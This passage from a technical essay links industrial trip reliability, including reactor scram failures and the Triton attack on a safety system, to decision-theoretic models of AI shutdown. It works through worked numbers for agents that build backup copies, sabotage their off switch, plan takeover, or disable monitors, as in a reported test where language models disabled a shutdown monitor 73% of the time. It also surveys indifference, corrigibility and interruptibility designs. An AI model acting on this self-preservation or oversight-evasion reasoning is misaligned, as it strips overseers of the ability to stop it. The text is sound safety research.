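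Operators also have to act when a trip fails, and analysts know much less about how well they do this. At some boiling-water reactors, operators would have about two minutes to start injecting boron after the worst kind of disturbance. NRC looked at 33 plants and found that the plants' own analysts estimated the chance of an operator failing at this task at anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in two. The plants have similar equipment, procedures and training, so most of that range must come from the analysts' assumptions.

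At the Nine Mile Point 2 plant in New York State, operators lost the display of rod positions and could not confirm that the reactor had shut down, although the rods were fully inserted. Following the emergency procedure, the crew reduced the pressure without anticipating that pumps would then send cold water into the reactor. If the rods had been out, the cold water could have caused a power surge.

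### Valves in oil and gas plants

There is much less evidence on whole trips in process plants, so engineers mostly study failures of parts. The difficulties include manufacturers' optimistic claims and the wide variety of equipment called "shutdown valves". *Modified Failure Rates for Safety Instrumented Systems based on Operational Experience*, a Norwegian master's thesis, found that a valve's reliability depended strongly on its size, how tightly it had to seal and what flowed through it.

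SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) bases its failure rates on feedback from plants and, for several sensors and final elements, gives different rates for different sizes and uses. Failure rates for similar equipment also differed among six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. An average rate from a handbook could therefore be quite wrong for a particular valve, and designers should replace it with one based on the plant's own experience as that accumulates.

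Field evidence on common-cause failures is scarcer still. According to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, few people outside the nuclear industry had studied them systematically. Norwegian researchers have since collected reported failures, and Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) base the beta factors and checklists in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* on operating experience, which is better than relying on a designer's judgement alone. But thousands of reactor records contained only a handful of serious common-cause events, and an ordinary plant will have few or none of its own.

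### An attack on the trip itself

In 2017 intruders placed malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes an attempt to disable the safety controllers. The attempt failed, and in August the system shut the plant down safely. The investigation that followed uncovered the software.

The plant had already shut down in June for the same reason. According to an article that InfoSec News circulated, staff mistakenly blamed a mechanical glitch, and the owners called in investigators only after the August shutdown. The consequences could have been catastrophic if the intruders had disabled the safety system and also made other equipment malfunction.

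The plant restarted after the June shutdown before anyone had discovered the intruders' software. An ordinary failure database would probably have listed the shutdown as a spurious trip, which counts as a safe failure. Someone reading that entry would have seen no sign that a dangerous failure had become more likely.

Failure rates could not have predicted the attack either. Multiplying d by q gives the chance of an unprotected demand only if the demand and the failure are independent. Intruders who could disable the trip and then create the demand would make both happen together, and the risk would depend on their skill, access and intentions. They would also have good reason to target whatever the redundant channels share, which is where the reactor studies found most of the failure probability.

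For equipment that does not plan, past trips are good evidence about future ones. A valve does not learn the test schedule by closing a thousand times, and engineers can pool its record with those of similar valves. An AI system that knows about its off switch might behave differently from an earlier version that did not, even with the same switch. A thousand successful shutdowns of the earlier version would be good evidence that the hardware works, but weak evidence about what the newer version would do before the next shutdown.

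## Agents that weigh every outcome by its probability

How an agent responds to the failure rate of its off switch depends mainly on whether it prefers to be running or off. A small model can illustrate the difference between the two cases, though its figures don't describe any real system.

### The value of a backup

Suppose people try to shut an agent down with probability d, and the trip fails with probability q. Beforehand, the agent can spend c on a backup copy of itself. The copy adds nothing while the original runs, but once the original is off, the copy's work is worth B by the agent's goal. An *ordinary maximizer* counts what happens after its own shutdown like any other outcome, weighted by its probability. From building the backup it expects to gain

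d(1 − q)B − c.

With d = 0.5, B = 100 and c = 1, the gain is 48.5 if the trip fails once in a hundred demands (q = 10⁻²) and 48.995 if it fails once in ten thousand (q = 10⁻⁴). Making the trip a hundred times more reliable makes the backup slightly more attractive, because the copy is useful only if the original has stopped, and a better trip stops it more often. A perfect trip would raise the gain to 49. The agent would skip the backup only if the trip failed more than 98% of the time, so no realistic reliability target would remove the incentive to build one.

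The other quantities matter far more. Halving d roughly halves the gain, and a backup that cost more than 50 would not be worth building.

### Where a small q still matters

The agent could also prepare for a failed trip, for example by planning how to use the minutes afterward to cut its connection to the switch. If the preparation uses resources worth c and adds a value V only when the trip fails, the agent gains by preparing when dqV is greater than c. With d = 0.5 and c = 1, V has to exceed 200 when q is 10⁻² and 20,000 when q is 10⁻⁴, so a more reliable trip does discourage this kind of planning.

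The agent could also sabotage the trip to raise q, the probability that shutdown fails. Let d be the probability of a shutdown demand and R the value to the agent of continuing to run after one. Without a backup, sabotage is worth d times R times the increase in q. If d is 0.5 and R is 1,000, disabling the trip completely is worth 495 when q starts at 10⁻² and almost 500 when it starts at 10⁻⁴. Better engineering therefore slightly increases the incentive here too, although it may also make the sabotage harder.

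Sabotage and backups are partial substitutes. An agent with a copy worth 100 loses only 900 when it is shut down, so disabling the trip is worth about 450 to it instead of 500. If the copy were as good as the original, the agent would gain nothing by disabling the trip. An agent that does not disable the trip may therefore have already built a backup.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies the sabotage decision over many time steps. The agent earns r per step, and in each step people shut it down with probability p. It values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now. At any point it can pay a one-time cost C to take over and end the threat for good, and the takeover always succeeds. Staying under human control is worth

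r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

and taking over at once is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, these come to about 50.25r and 99r − C, so a takeover pays if it costs less than about 48.75r.

The switch in this model never fails. If one shutdown attempt in a hundred failed, p would in effect drop to 0.0099, and the threshold for C would move only to about 48.5r. The agent's patience matters much more. By the same formulas, an agent with γ below about 0.91 would not take over even if C were zero, because it would lose a step's reward while taking over.

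*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) objects that p and C are not fixed. An agent could cooperate while it depended on people and meanwhile build capacity they couldn't switch off. Potapov's example, a machine industry in space, is remote. But an agent whose ordinary job included installing software on many machines could reduce its exposure to shutdown in the same gradual way, and each step might require very little of it.

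### Agents that want to be off

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that the sign of an agent's rewards can determine whether it avoids shutdown or seeks it. They study idealised agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that these agents value death exactly as they would value a state that gave zero reward forever.

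Death always has a value of zero. If an agent knows its environment and all its rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If all its rewards are negative instead, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it can here because the value of death stays at zero while the values of other outcomes fall.

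Their results also bear on what an agent would believe about q. AIXI never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the true chance. The d and q in the model above are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that learned only from its survival could end up with values far from the engineers' figures. An agent that could read the maintenance records would presumably make more accurate estimates.

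Now suppose that being off is worth S to an agent, and that its first means of shutdown fails with probability q. It can spend c on a second means, which fails with probability r when the first has failed. The second means adds

q(1 − r)S − c.

This formula has no d because the agent wants to be off whether or not anyone demands it. With r = 0.1, S = 100 and c = 1, the second means is worth building only if q is above about 1.1 × 10⁻². With S = 10⁶, the threshold drops to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. A switch that failed once in a thousand times would be good enough for the agent with S = 100 but not for the one with S = 10⁶. Even a switch at the lower limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁵, would not be reliable enough for the agent with S = 10⁶.

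So reliability can remove this agent's motive, which it could not do for the ordinary maximizer. But the result depends on the ratio of S to c, which is hard to know. Common-cause failures also matter, because a second button on the same circuit would have a high r. The agent would do better to find a means of shutdown that shared little with the first, which might be one its designers had not intended.

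For an agent with no goal except shutdown, such as those Goldstein and Robinson propose, it isn't obvious what c could be. Time and computing power have no value to it in themselves, so c is above zero only if building the backup makes shutdown less likely, for instance because people notice and intervene. If building it lowers the chance of shutdown by k, then c = kS, and S cancels out. The backup is then worth building when q is greater than k/(1 − r). With k = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.1 × 10⁻³ however much the agent values being off. If k is zero, the backup is worth building for any q above zero.

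Goldstein and Robinson call the general problem *entrenchment*. An agent with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips may be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, but it can always count them again or make more. If it maximizes expected utility, never completely rules out failure and has no other goals, it has no reason to stop.

Goldstein and Robinson think that shutdown-seeking agents would mostly avoid this. An agent cannot keep checking after it has shut down, and while it is still thinking, it can be certain that it has not. It could then try again, so it would need a backup in advance only if a failed attempt might prevent later ones. They consider an agent that might disempower humanity before pressing the button to guard against this, and reply that people might stop it, so an ordinary attempt would be more reliable. In the terms above, they are assuming that k is larger than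 q(1 − r), which is plausible for an agent that people could still stop but less so for a much more powerful one.

The agent's behaviour also depends on the details of its goal. An agent that sought only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against being permanently disabled while it was off. One that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy them all, and perhaps much else.

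### Conitzer's nested sandboxes

A system whose only goal is to be shut down is of little use if it can shut down immediately. Goldstein and Robinson suggest locking the shutdown button in a safe and giving the AI access once it has done enough useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it can open the safe and will shut itself down instead of harming anyone.

Vincent Conitzer develops this idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. His AI has shutdown as its primary goal and helping people as its secondary one. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weaker so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it quickly. Between the two is a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button. For example, designers could set up a public website that releases the AI from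 the inner sandbox as soon as the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then shut itself down almost at once.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who follow this plan will never create a dangerous AI. It requires that for every dangerous set of capabilities there is a lower set for which four assumptions hold:

1. Any AI with at least the lower set can break out of the inner sandbox.
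2. Developers at some point test an AI that falls between the two sets, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop making stronger AI.

Under these assumptions, developers would have to test the intermediate AI before they could reach the dangerous one, and they would stop when the intermediate AI shut itself down. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. Designers might overlook a dangerous capability, abilities might jump past the window between the two sets, or a company might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and continuing.

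The proof also assumes that pressing the button works. If it failed one time in a thousand, the consequences would depend on the second assumption. An AI inside the window is too weak to launch other systems, so it would probably press the button again. A stronger AI that developers had reached in one jump could, as Conitzer warns, start other AI systems to make sure it was shut down. It might also delay its own shutdown while it prepared backup plans. A reliable button reduces this risk, but developers would still need to test in small steps.

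If "primary" means that even a tiny gain in the chance of shutdown outweighs any amount of helpfulness, then S is infinitely large compared with c, and no q above zero is low enough. Conitzer seems to want something weaker, since he hopes to get the AI to soon give up trying to escape and do its task. He also notes that an AI might help other AIs to shut down. Under some decision theories, its choice to help would be evidence that similar AIs would help it in return.

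### Do most goals favour staying on?

*Instrumental convergence* is the usual argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep operating, and so to avoid shutdown.

Thornley's first theorem makes part of this precise. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose these actions make the chance of a press 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent values a future with the button unpressed at 10 and a future with it pressed at 0, the actions have expected values of 5, 9 and 1, so it tries to prevent the press. If the values are swapped, it tries to cause a press.

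The theorem does not need these numbers, or even an agent that maximizes expected utility. It needs six conditions, stated here in terms of "prospects", which are sets of possible futures with their probabilities:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by the prospects it expects to follow.
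- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects that it considers equally good.
- If it likes one prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the one and a lower chance of the other.

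An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the unpressed future, and to cause one if it prefers the pressed future. A shutdown mechanism that sometimes failed would make the two futures more alike but would not change which one the agent preferred, so the conclusion holds for any failure probability q below 1.

Thornley's other theorems suggest that useful agents will often have such a preference and will make sacrifices to act on it. In one example, an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer and can compare any two futures. It could discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

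Thorstad accepts most of the conditions but doubts that they describe the cases people worry about. His counterexample is his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. The dog prefers eating to not eating, but prefers not eating once he has asked. Thornley's set-up does not include a request.

Thorstad argues that adding one changes two things. First, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, so the agent may conclude that being shut down is better. Second, an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it ignored a request, which violates the condition that it doesn't care about interfering with the button. Thornley responds to proposals of this kind that developers could not be confident they had trained in a strong and general enough aversion. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well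 short of perfect obedience and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

He also thinks the instrumental-convergence argument does not prove enough to support fears of existential catastrophe. It would have to show that agents would resist shutdown when their own actions were about to cause such a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

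In another formal argument, Krakovna and Kramar assume that every reward function consistent with an agent's training is equally likely. In some unfamiliar situations, most of these functions favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

These objections weaken the claim that almost any capable agent would resist shutdown. They apply less to backups, because an agent can build one long before anyone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog obeys a command it has heard, whereas an agent that refrained from making a copy would have to respect a request nobody had yet made and recognise that the copy would defeat that request.

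### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent might have its own reason to respect a shutdown request. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

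Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

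In the same example, suppose Rob could leave behind a program that booked the hotel even if Alice refused. She refuses in 40% of cases, when the booking is worth −20 on average, so the program has an expected value of −8 before counting the resources spent on it. B is negative for this agent because Alice's refusal means she doesn't want the work the backup would continue. Making the switch more reliable therefore gives the agent no reason to work around it.

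Neth's main objection is that people's answers can be misleading. Suppose Rob now thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always right. If they are wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better not to ask once ε is above about 1.2%, which is well below HSE's error rate for a typical operator. Above the same threshold, the program that ignores her refusal is also worth having, leaving aside what it takes to build.

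Neth also points out that an agent could listen to Alice and still overrule her. Whether it defers to her depends on what it believed beforehand, and getting those beliefs right may be as hard for designers as specifying the right goal. Some agents might not even want to listen, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcomes or are unsure that they will update their beliefs correctly.

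A difference in knowledge can also give an assistant reason to avoid the off switch, even if the person makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The best expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always waits for permission, but 1.75 if it runs code for the older version without asking and waits only when the code is for the newer one. The person also gains from this, so avoiding the off switch is not always against their interests. But giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less, which makes this incentive hard to design around.

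### When a backup is not worth building

If an agent gives no weight to what happens after it is off, B is zero and the agent has no motive to build a backup. Martin and colleagues describe agents of this kind, which receive reward only while they are alive. The one with positive rewards would avoid death but gain nothing from leaving a successor. A deadline could have a similar effect. If the chess robot cared only about games won before midnight, a copy that started after midnight would be worthless to it. An agent that wants a task finished does have a motive to build a backup, because a copy can finish the task.

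The agent also loses its motive to build backups if doing so lowers its utility enough. In the first example, it stops when this loss, c, passes about 50. The loss can include the risk of getting caught. If people had a one-in-ten chance of finding the copy and their response lowered the agent's utility by 600, the expected loss would be 60, and the agent would no longer gain by building the backup. By comparison, lowering the trip's failure probability from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ raised the gain from a backup by about 0.5, which slightly strengthened the motive.

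An agent can respect a shutdown request without any such penalty. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could justify evading it. The priority applies only when the person has said "shut down".

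The agent's incentive to build backups depends largely on what has priority. If a rule against evading shutdown has priority, and the rule covers copies made in advance, B no longer matters. If the outcome of being off has priority, the agent has the same problem as one that values shutdown infinitely, and any q above zero gives it a reason to arrange a second means of shutdown. A different approach is to adjust the agent's utilities so that q cancels out of its decision.

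## Agents made indifferent to shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that knew about this would first try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's utility function so that it does not care whether the explosives go off.

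Making an AI indifferent to shutdown would not make it better behaved. The blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives an example in which a person has a detonator that can blow up the AI. The AI's attempt to seize power fails 1% of the time if it ignores that person and 2% of the time if it also tries to control them, because a more complicated plan can go wrong in more ways. An AI that is indifferent to the explosion chooses the simpler plan, and the person can then blow it up.

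### The adjusted utility

Pressing the button triggers a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. If X = 1, the explosives go off and the trip is successful. If X = 0, which has probability q, nothing happens.

Take a group E of possible worlds that share exactly the same history up to X, including everything the agent has done. Some of them, E1, continue with X = 1, and the rest, E0, with X = 0. Let u be the agent's original utility, and let U(E1) and U(E0) be its probability-weighted averages over the two sets. The new utility, v, equals u in every world where X = 0 or where X never takes place. In the worlds of E1 it is

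v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The average of u over E1 is U(E1), so the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0). Over E0, v is the same as u, so its average there is also U(E0). The expected value of the whole group is then

(1 − q) × U(E0) + q × U(E0) = U(E0),

and q has dropped out. This gives Armstrong's theorem: until X happens, the agent makes the same choices whatever the probability of X = 1.

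Grouping worlds by history fixes a flaw that Nick Bostrom found in an earlier version, which compared all the X = 1 worlds with all the X = 0 worlds. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two with X = 0 are worth 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 are both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each X = 1 world. If the agent then learns something that rules out the X = 0 world worth 0 and one of the X = 1 worlds, it expects 2 if the trip fails (X = 0) and 1 if it succeeds (X = 1), so it is no longer indifferent. This can't happen to worlds with the same history, because the agent can't tell them apart by anything it observes before X.

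### The chess robot again

Suppose the chess robot's operators are certain to press its off switch at the end of the evening, and the switch fails with probability 0.001. The robot can win 20 games before then, and 1,000 more if the switch fails. It is considering two other plans, each of which would reduce its wins this evening from 20 to 10. It could build a copy that starts only if the robot is off and then wins 500 games. Or it could study openings, which would raise its later wins from 1,000 to 1,100 if the switch fails.

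| Plan | Wins if the trip fails | Wins if the trip works | Value to an ordinary maximizer | Value to the indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play as usual | 1,020 | 20 | 21 | 1,020 |
| Build the copy | 1,010 | 510 | 510.5 | 1,010 |
| Study openings | 1,110 | 10 | 11.1 | 1,110 |

The ordinary maximizer builds the copy, but the indifferent agent ranks that option last. The correction is worth 1,000 games if the robot plays as usual but only 500 if it builds the copy, and this reduction cancels everything the copy would win.

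The indifferent agent studies openings, even though this will help it only one time in a thousand. An ordinary maximizer would prefer studying to playing as usual only if q were above 0.1. The indifferent agent studies openings regardless of whether q is 0.1 or 10⁻⁹.

### Acting as if the trip will fail

The agent can have perfectly accurate beliefs about the trip and still act as if the trip were certain to fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief". They show that it also results from a simpler scheme that gives the agent a fixed reward whenever the event happens, provided the agent cannot influence the event. They compare this behavior to betting on one side of a coin at any odds.

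In the earlier example, an ordinary maximizer would prepare against a q of 10⁻⁴ only if V, the value of being prepared if the trip failed, exceeded 20,000. For the indifferent agent the threshold is 2, and no improvement in the trip's reliability would raise it.

This agent places no value on a backup that is useful only after a successful shutdown. But it might still build a copy to work alongside it and double its output, because that copy would be useful if shutdown failed. The copy would keep running after the original was destroyed, unless someone had wired it to the same explosives.

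The agent is also indifferent to what happens after a successful shutdown, which makes it easy to exploit. In the discussion below the blog post, Armstrong explains that the agent gives full weight to a reward promised for X = 0 and none to a reward promised for X = 1. Someone who wanted a copy left running could therefore persuade the agent to leave one by promising a reward only if the trip failed. If the trip were reliable, that person would almost never have to deliver the reward.

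An agent that is indifferent to the trip can still have reasons to avoid the press. Suppose operators who saw the switch fail would cut the chess robot's power a few minutes later, so that it won only 5 more games. Being pressed would then be worth 25 games to it, compared with 1,020 if nobody pressed, so it would have a strong reason to keep the operators away from the switch. A reader of the blog post objected that an AI like this would avoid alarming the person with the detonator, who might have other ways to stop it, and would seem cooperative until it was too powerful to stop. Armstrong agreed that the explosives might make little difference, but thought the AI might deal with other threats first, which would give people time. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about a shutdown reward equal to what the system would expect once it got to the button.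 The system may still find a route around the button, or turn itself into an agent without a button.

### Why q cannot be zero

U(E0) is an average, calculated by dividing by the probability of E0. If the trip can never fail, that probability and the total being averaged are both zero, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong therefore preferred a quantum measurement, or failing that a coin toss in a chaotic environment, so that the AI could not work out the result in advance. A valve that might be stuck would be a poor choice for X, because an agent could inspect it and become certain it would close.

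This requirement hardly conflicts with the engineers' targets. If worn hardware already makes q 10⁻⁴, a deliberate failure chance of 10⁻⁹ barely increases it.

The agent has no reason to sabotage hardware that acts after X, such as the valve, before X is determined. Worlds where X = 1 but the valve sticks belong to E1, where the correction cancels any gain. Once X = 1 has happened, though, the correction is a fixed number and the agent goes back to maximizing u, so it has an incentive to make the valve stick. Explosives leave it no time to act on this incentive, but a shutdown that took ten minutes might.

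Armstrong also warned about AIs that rewrite their own utility functions. He thought an indifferent AI would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another, since it would have no reason to do otherwise. But he said this could go wrong if another agent threatened to blow up any AI with such a utility function, or if the AI raised the value of defecting in worlds where X never takes place. Armstrong and O'Rourke later found a similar weakness in a related method, which gives an agent a one-off reward correction when people change its reward function. The agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest making the correction slightly unequal, so that the agent has a small reason to keep it.

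### Indifference to the press

Armstrong was also a co-author of *Corrigibility*, in which Soares and colleagues compensate the agent for the press instead of the explosion. The programmers write two utility functions, UN for normal operation and US, which rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is UN. If somebody does, it is US + f, where

f = E[UN | no press] − E[US | press].

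Both expectations depend on the agent's first action. The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Every first action is then worth E[UN | no press], so the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. After a press, f is fixed and the agent wants to shut down, so it has the same motives as a shutdown-seeking agent.

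If the model includes a trip that fails with probability q, q cancels, because a less reliable trip lowers E[US | press] and raises f by the same amount. Even q = 0 doesn't cause a division by zero. That happens if the agent is certain that somebody will press the button, because "no press" then has zero probability.

The two kinds of indifference therefore lead to different behaviour. The table shows what each agent expects to gain, before any press, from three actions that each reduce its utility by c. As before, B is what the copy is worth once the original is off, and R is what continuing to run is worth.

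| Agent | Copy useful only after a successful shutdown | Preparation useful only after a failed trip | Disabling the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximizer | d(1 − q)B − c | dqV − c | d(1 − q)R − c |
| Indifferent to whether the trip works | −c | dV − c | −c |
| Indifferent to the press | −c | −c | −c |

An agent that is indifferent to the press would do none of these things, which makes it look safest, but it also has no incentive to repair the trip, since doing so is worth −c to it. If it managed a plant's maintenance and could save a minute by skipping a proof test of its own shutdown valve, it would skip the test. Putting off a yearly test for ten years would raise q about tenfold, even if the agent never tried to raise it.

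### Successors and managed news

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, but that takes extra work. Suppose leaving the feature out saves 0.01 units of UN and makes shutdown worse by a million units of US. The penalty term in f shrinks by a million, which cancels the loss, and the bonus term grows by 0.01, so the agent leaves the feature out for a net gain of 0.01. It doesn't object to successors that obey the button, but it won't give up any utility to create them.

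They also found that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose UN is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[UN | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. It would also remove any device that pressed the button on heads, and if the programmers tended to shut it down after good news, it would want to change the programmers. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button.

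A reader of the blog post proposed entering a lottery and arranging to die if the ticket lost. This trick doesn't work against Armstrong's 2010 version, because the ticket has already lost by the time X happens, whether X turns out to be 1 or 0. The correction therefore gives the agent only the value of a losing ticket. This defence works only if the agent can't influence X.

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem but expected the successor problem to be harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate one counterfactual method with a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. The robot learns to give everyone a wristband. If its reward instead depends on whether a guest would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked ID, it gives them only to people it believes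 are old enough. Because the reward no longer depends on the actual event, the method doesn't suit cases where people want real control.

Another method, which *Human Control* calls causal indifference, evaluates the agent's actions as if something it cannot influence had determined the instruction. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown instruction and to avoid building successors that ignore one, but no reason to keep people properly informed. It would also presumably make q matter to the agent's decision again, because an agent that values a successful shutdown has a reason to want a reliable trip, and perhaps a second one.

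### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

An agent that learns from experience can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, people shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers would rather it went out. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button because being shut down loses it reward.

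"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and having the agent learn as if it would never be interrupted again. Q-learning, which values each action by the best action that could follow it, already learns this way. Sarsa, which learns from the action that actually follows, does not, but a small change to its update rule fixes that.

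If every button press in some situation took effect, the agent might never learn what would have happened next. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a press take effect with probability θ. This means that 1 − θ is a failure probability q built into the agent deliberately, in addition to any hardware failures. Their definition requires some sequence of θ that tends to 1 over time and still lets the agent's policy become optimal, judged as if the interruptions had stopped. So θ can stay below 1 at every finite time, but q must shrink towards zero.

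For Q-learning, it is enough for q to fall as k/√n, where n is the number of visits to a situation and k is a constant no greater than 1, provided random exploration declines at the same rate. With k = 1, q reaches 0.1 after a hundred visits and 0.001 after a million. A smaller k lowers q from the start but gives the agent fewer chances to explore past the interruption.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker result, about average performance, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. At step t, the probability q that a shutdown fails is 1/log(t + 1), which reaches 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.01 only after about 10⁴³. An engineer therefore could not use this schedule for a shutdown system that must meet SIL 2 (a failure probability below 0.01) from the first day. The paper leaves open whether q could fall faster without losing the guarantees.

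These results don't cover backups. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) adds that the method works only if the model's states leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals, so the model can't represent an agent that copies itself or cuts the wire to its shutdown button.

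### Later designs

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars are worth 1 both before and after the press. The agent gives up some production to lobby for a later press. One set of simulations changes the value of electric cars after the press. The agent lobbies for delay when that value is 1.5, doesn't lobby when it is exactly 2, and lobbies for an earlier press when it is 2.5. Programmers would have trouble finding the value that stops the lobbying in advance, so Holtman has the agent calculate the correction when the button is pressed.

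Holtman proves that this design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including the one about successors, in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. The agents also have a reason to protect the parts of their design that make them accept correction. But a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break those parts. Holtman also later described an agent that met all the requirements and was still less corrigible than people would want.

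Hudson lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without penalty, so avoiding shutdown any other way, such as by detouring to a button that blocks the signal, would waste effort. Hudson then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore plans as if no shutdown would ever take effect, but accepts a shutdown request when one comes. As in Armstrong's design, the shutdown mechanism's real failure rate doesn't affect the agent's plans, but the option to refuse adds a new way for shutdown to fail.

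Hudson tested a version of this by describing the adjusted goal in the instructions of three language models. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do this. Models whose only goal was to pass disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they knew they could. With the adjusted goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still tried to exploit the tests in about 92% of cases.

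Hudson covers successors by letting the agent refuse updates on their behalf too, and by penalising any action that creates a successor without the same kind of goal. The proof assumes a known list of such actions. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on a goal that doesn't accept updates. Leaving a script running as part of the agent's ordinary work would not be on that list.

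## Agents neutral about when they are shut down, and the successors they might build

The indifference designs cancel the effect of q by compensating the agent for what it loses. Thornley instead proposes changing which outcomes the agent can compare. His agents prefer one future to another only if they run equally long in both, so they don't care when shutdown comes. They also ignore q and every other probability that affects how long they run. It is much less clear whether this would keep them from building successors.

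### Lives of the same length

A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley wants developers to train agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

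He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. A paperclip-making agent with POST would always take five paperclips over four in lives of equal length. It would choose at random between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with a million.

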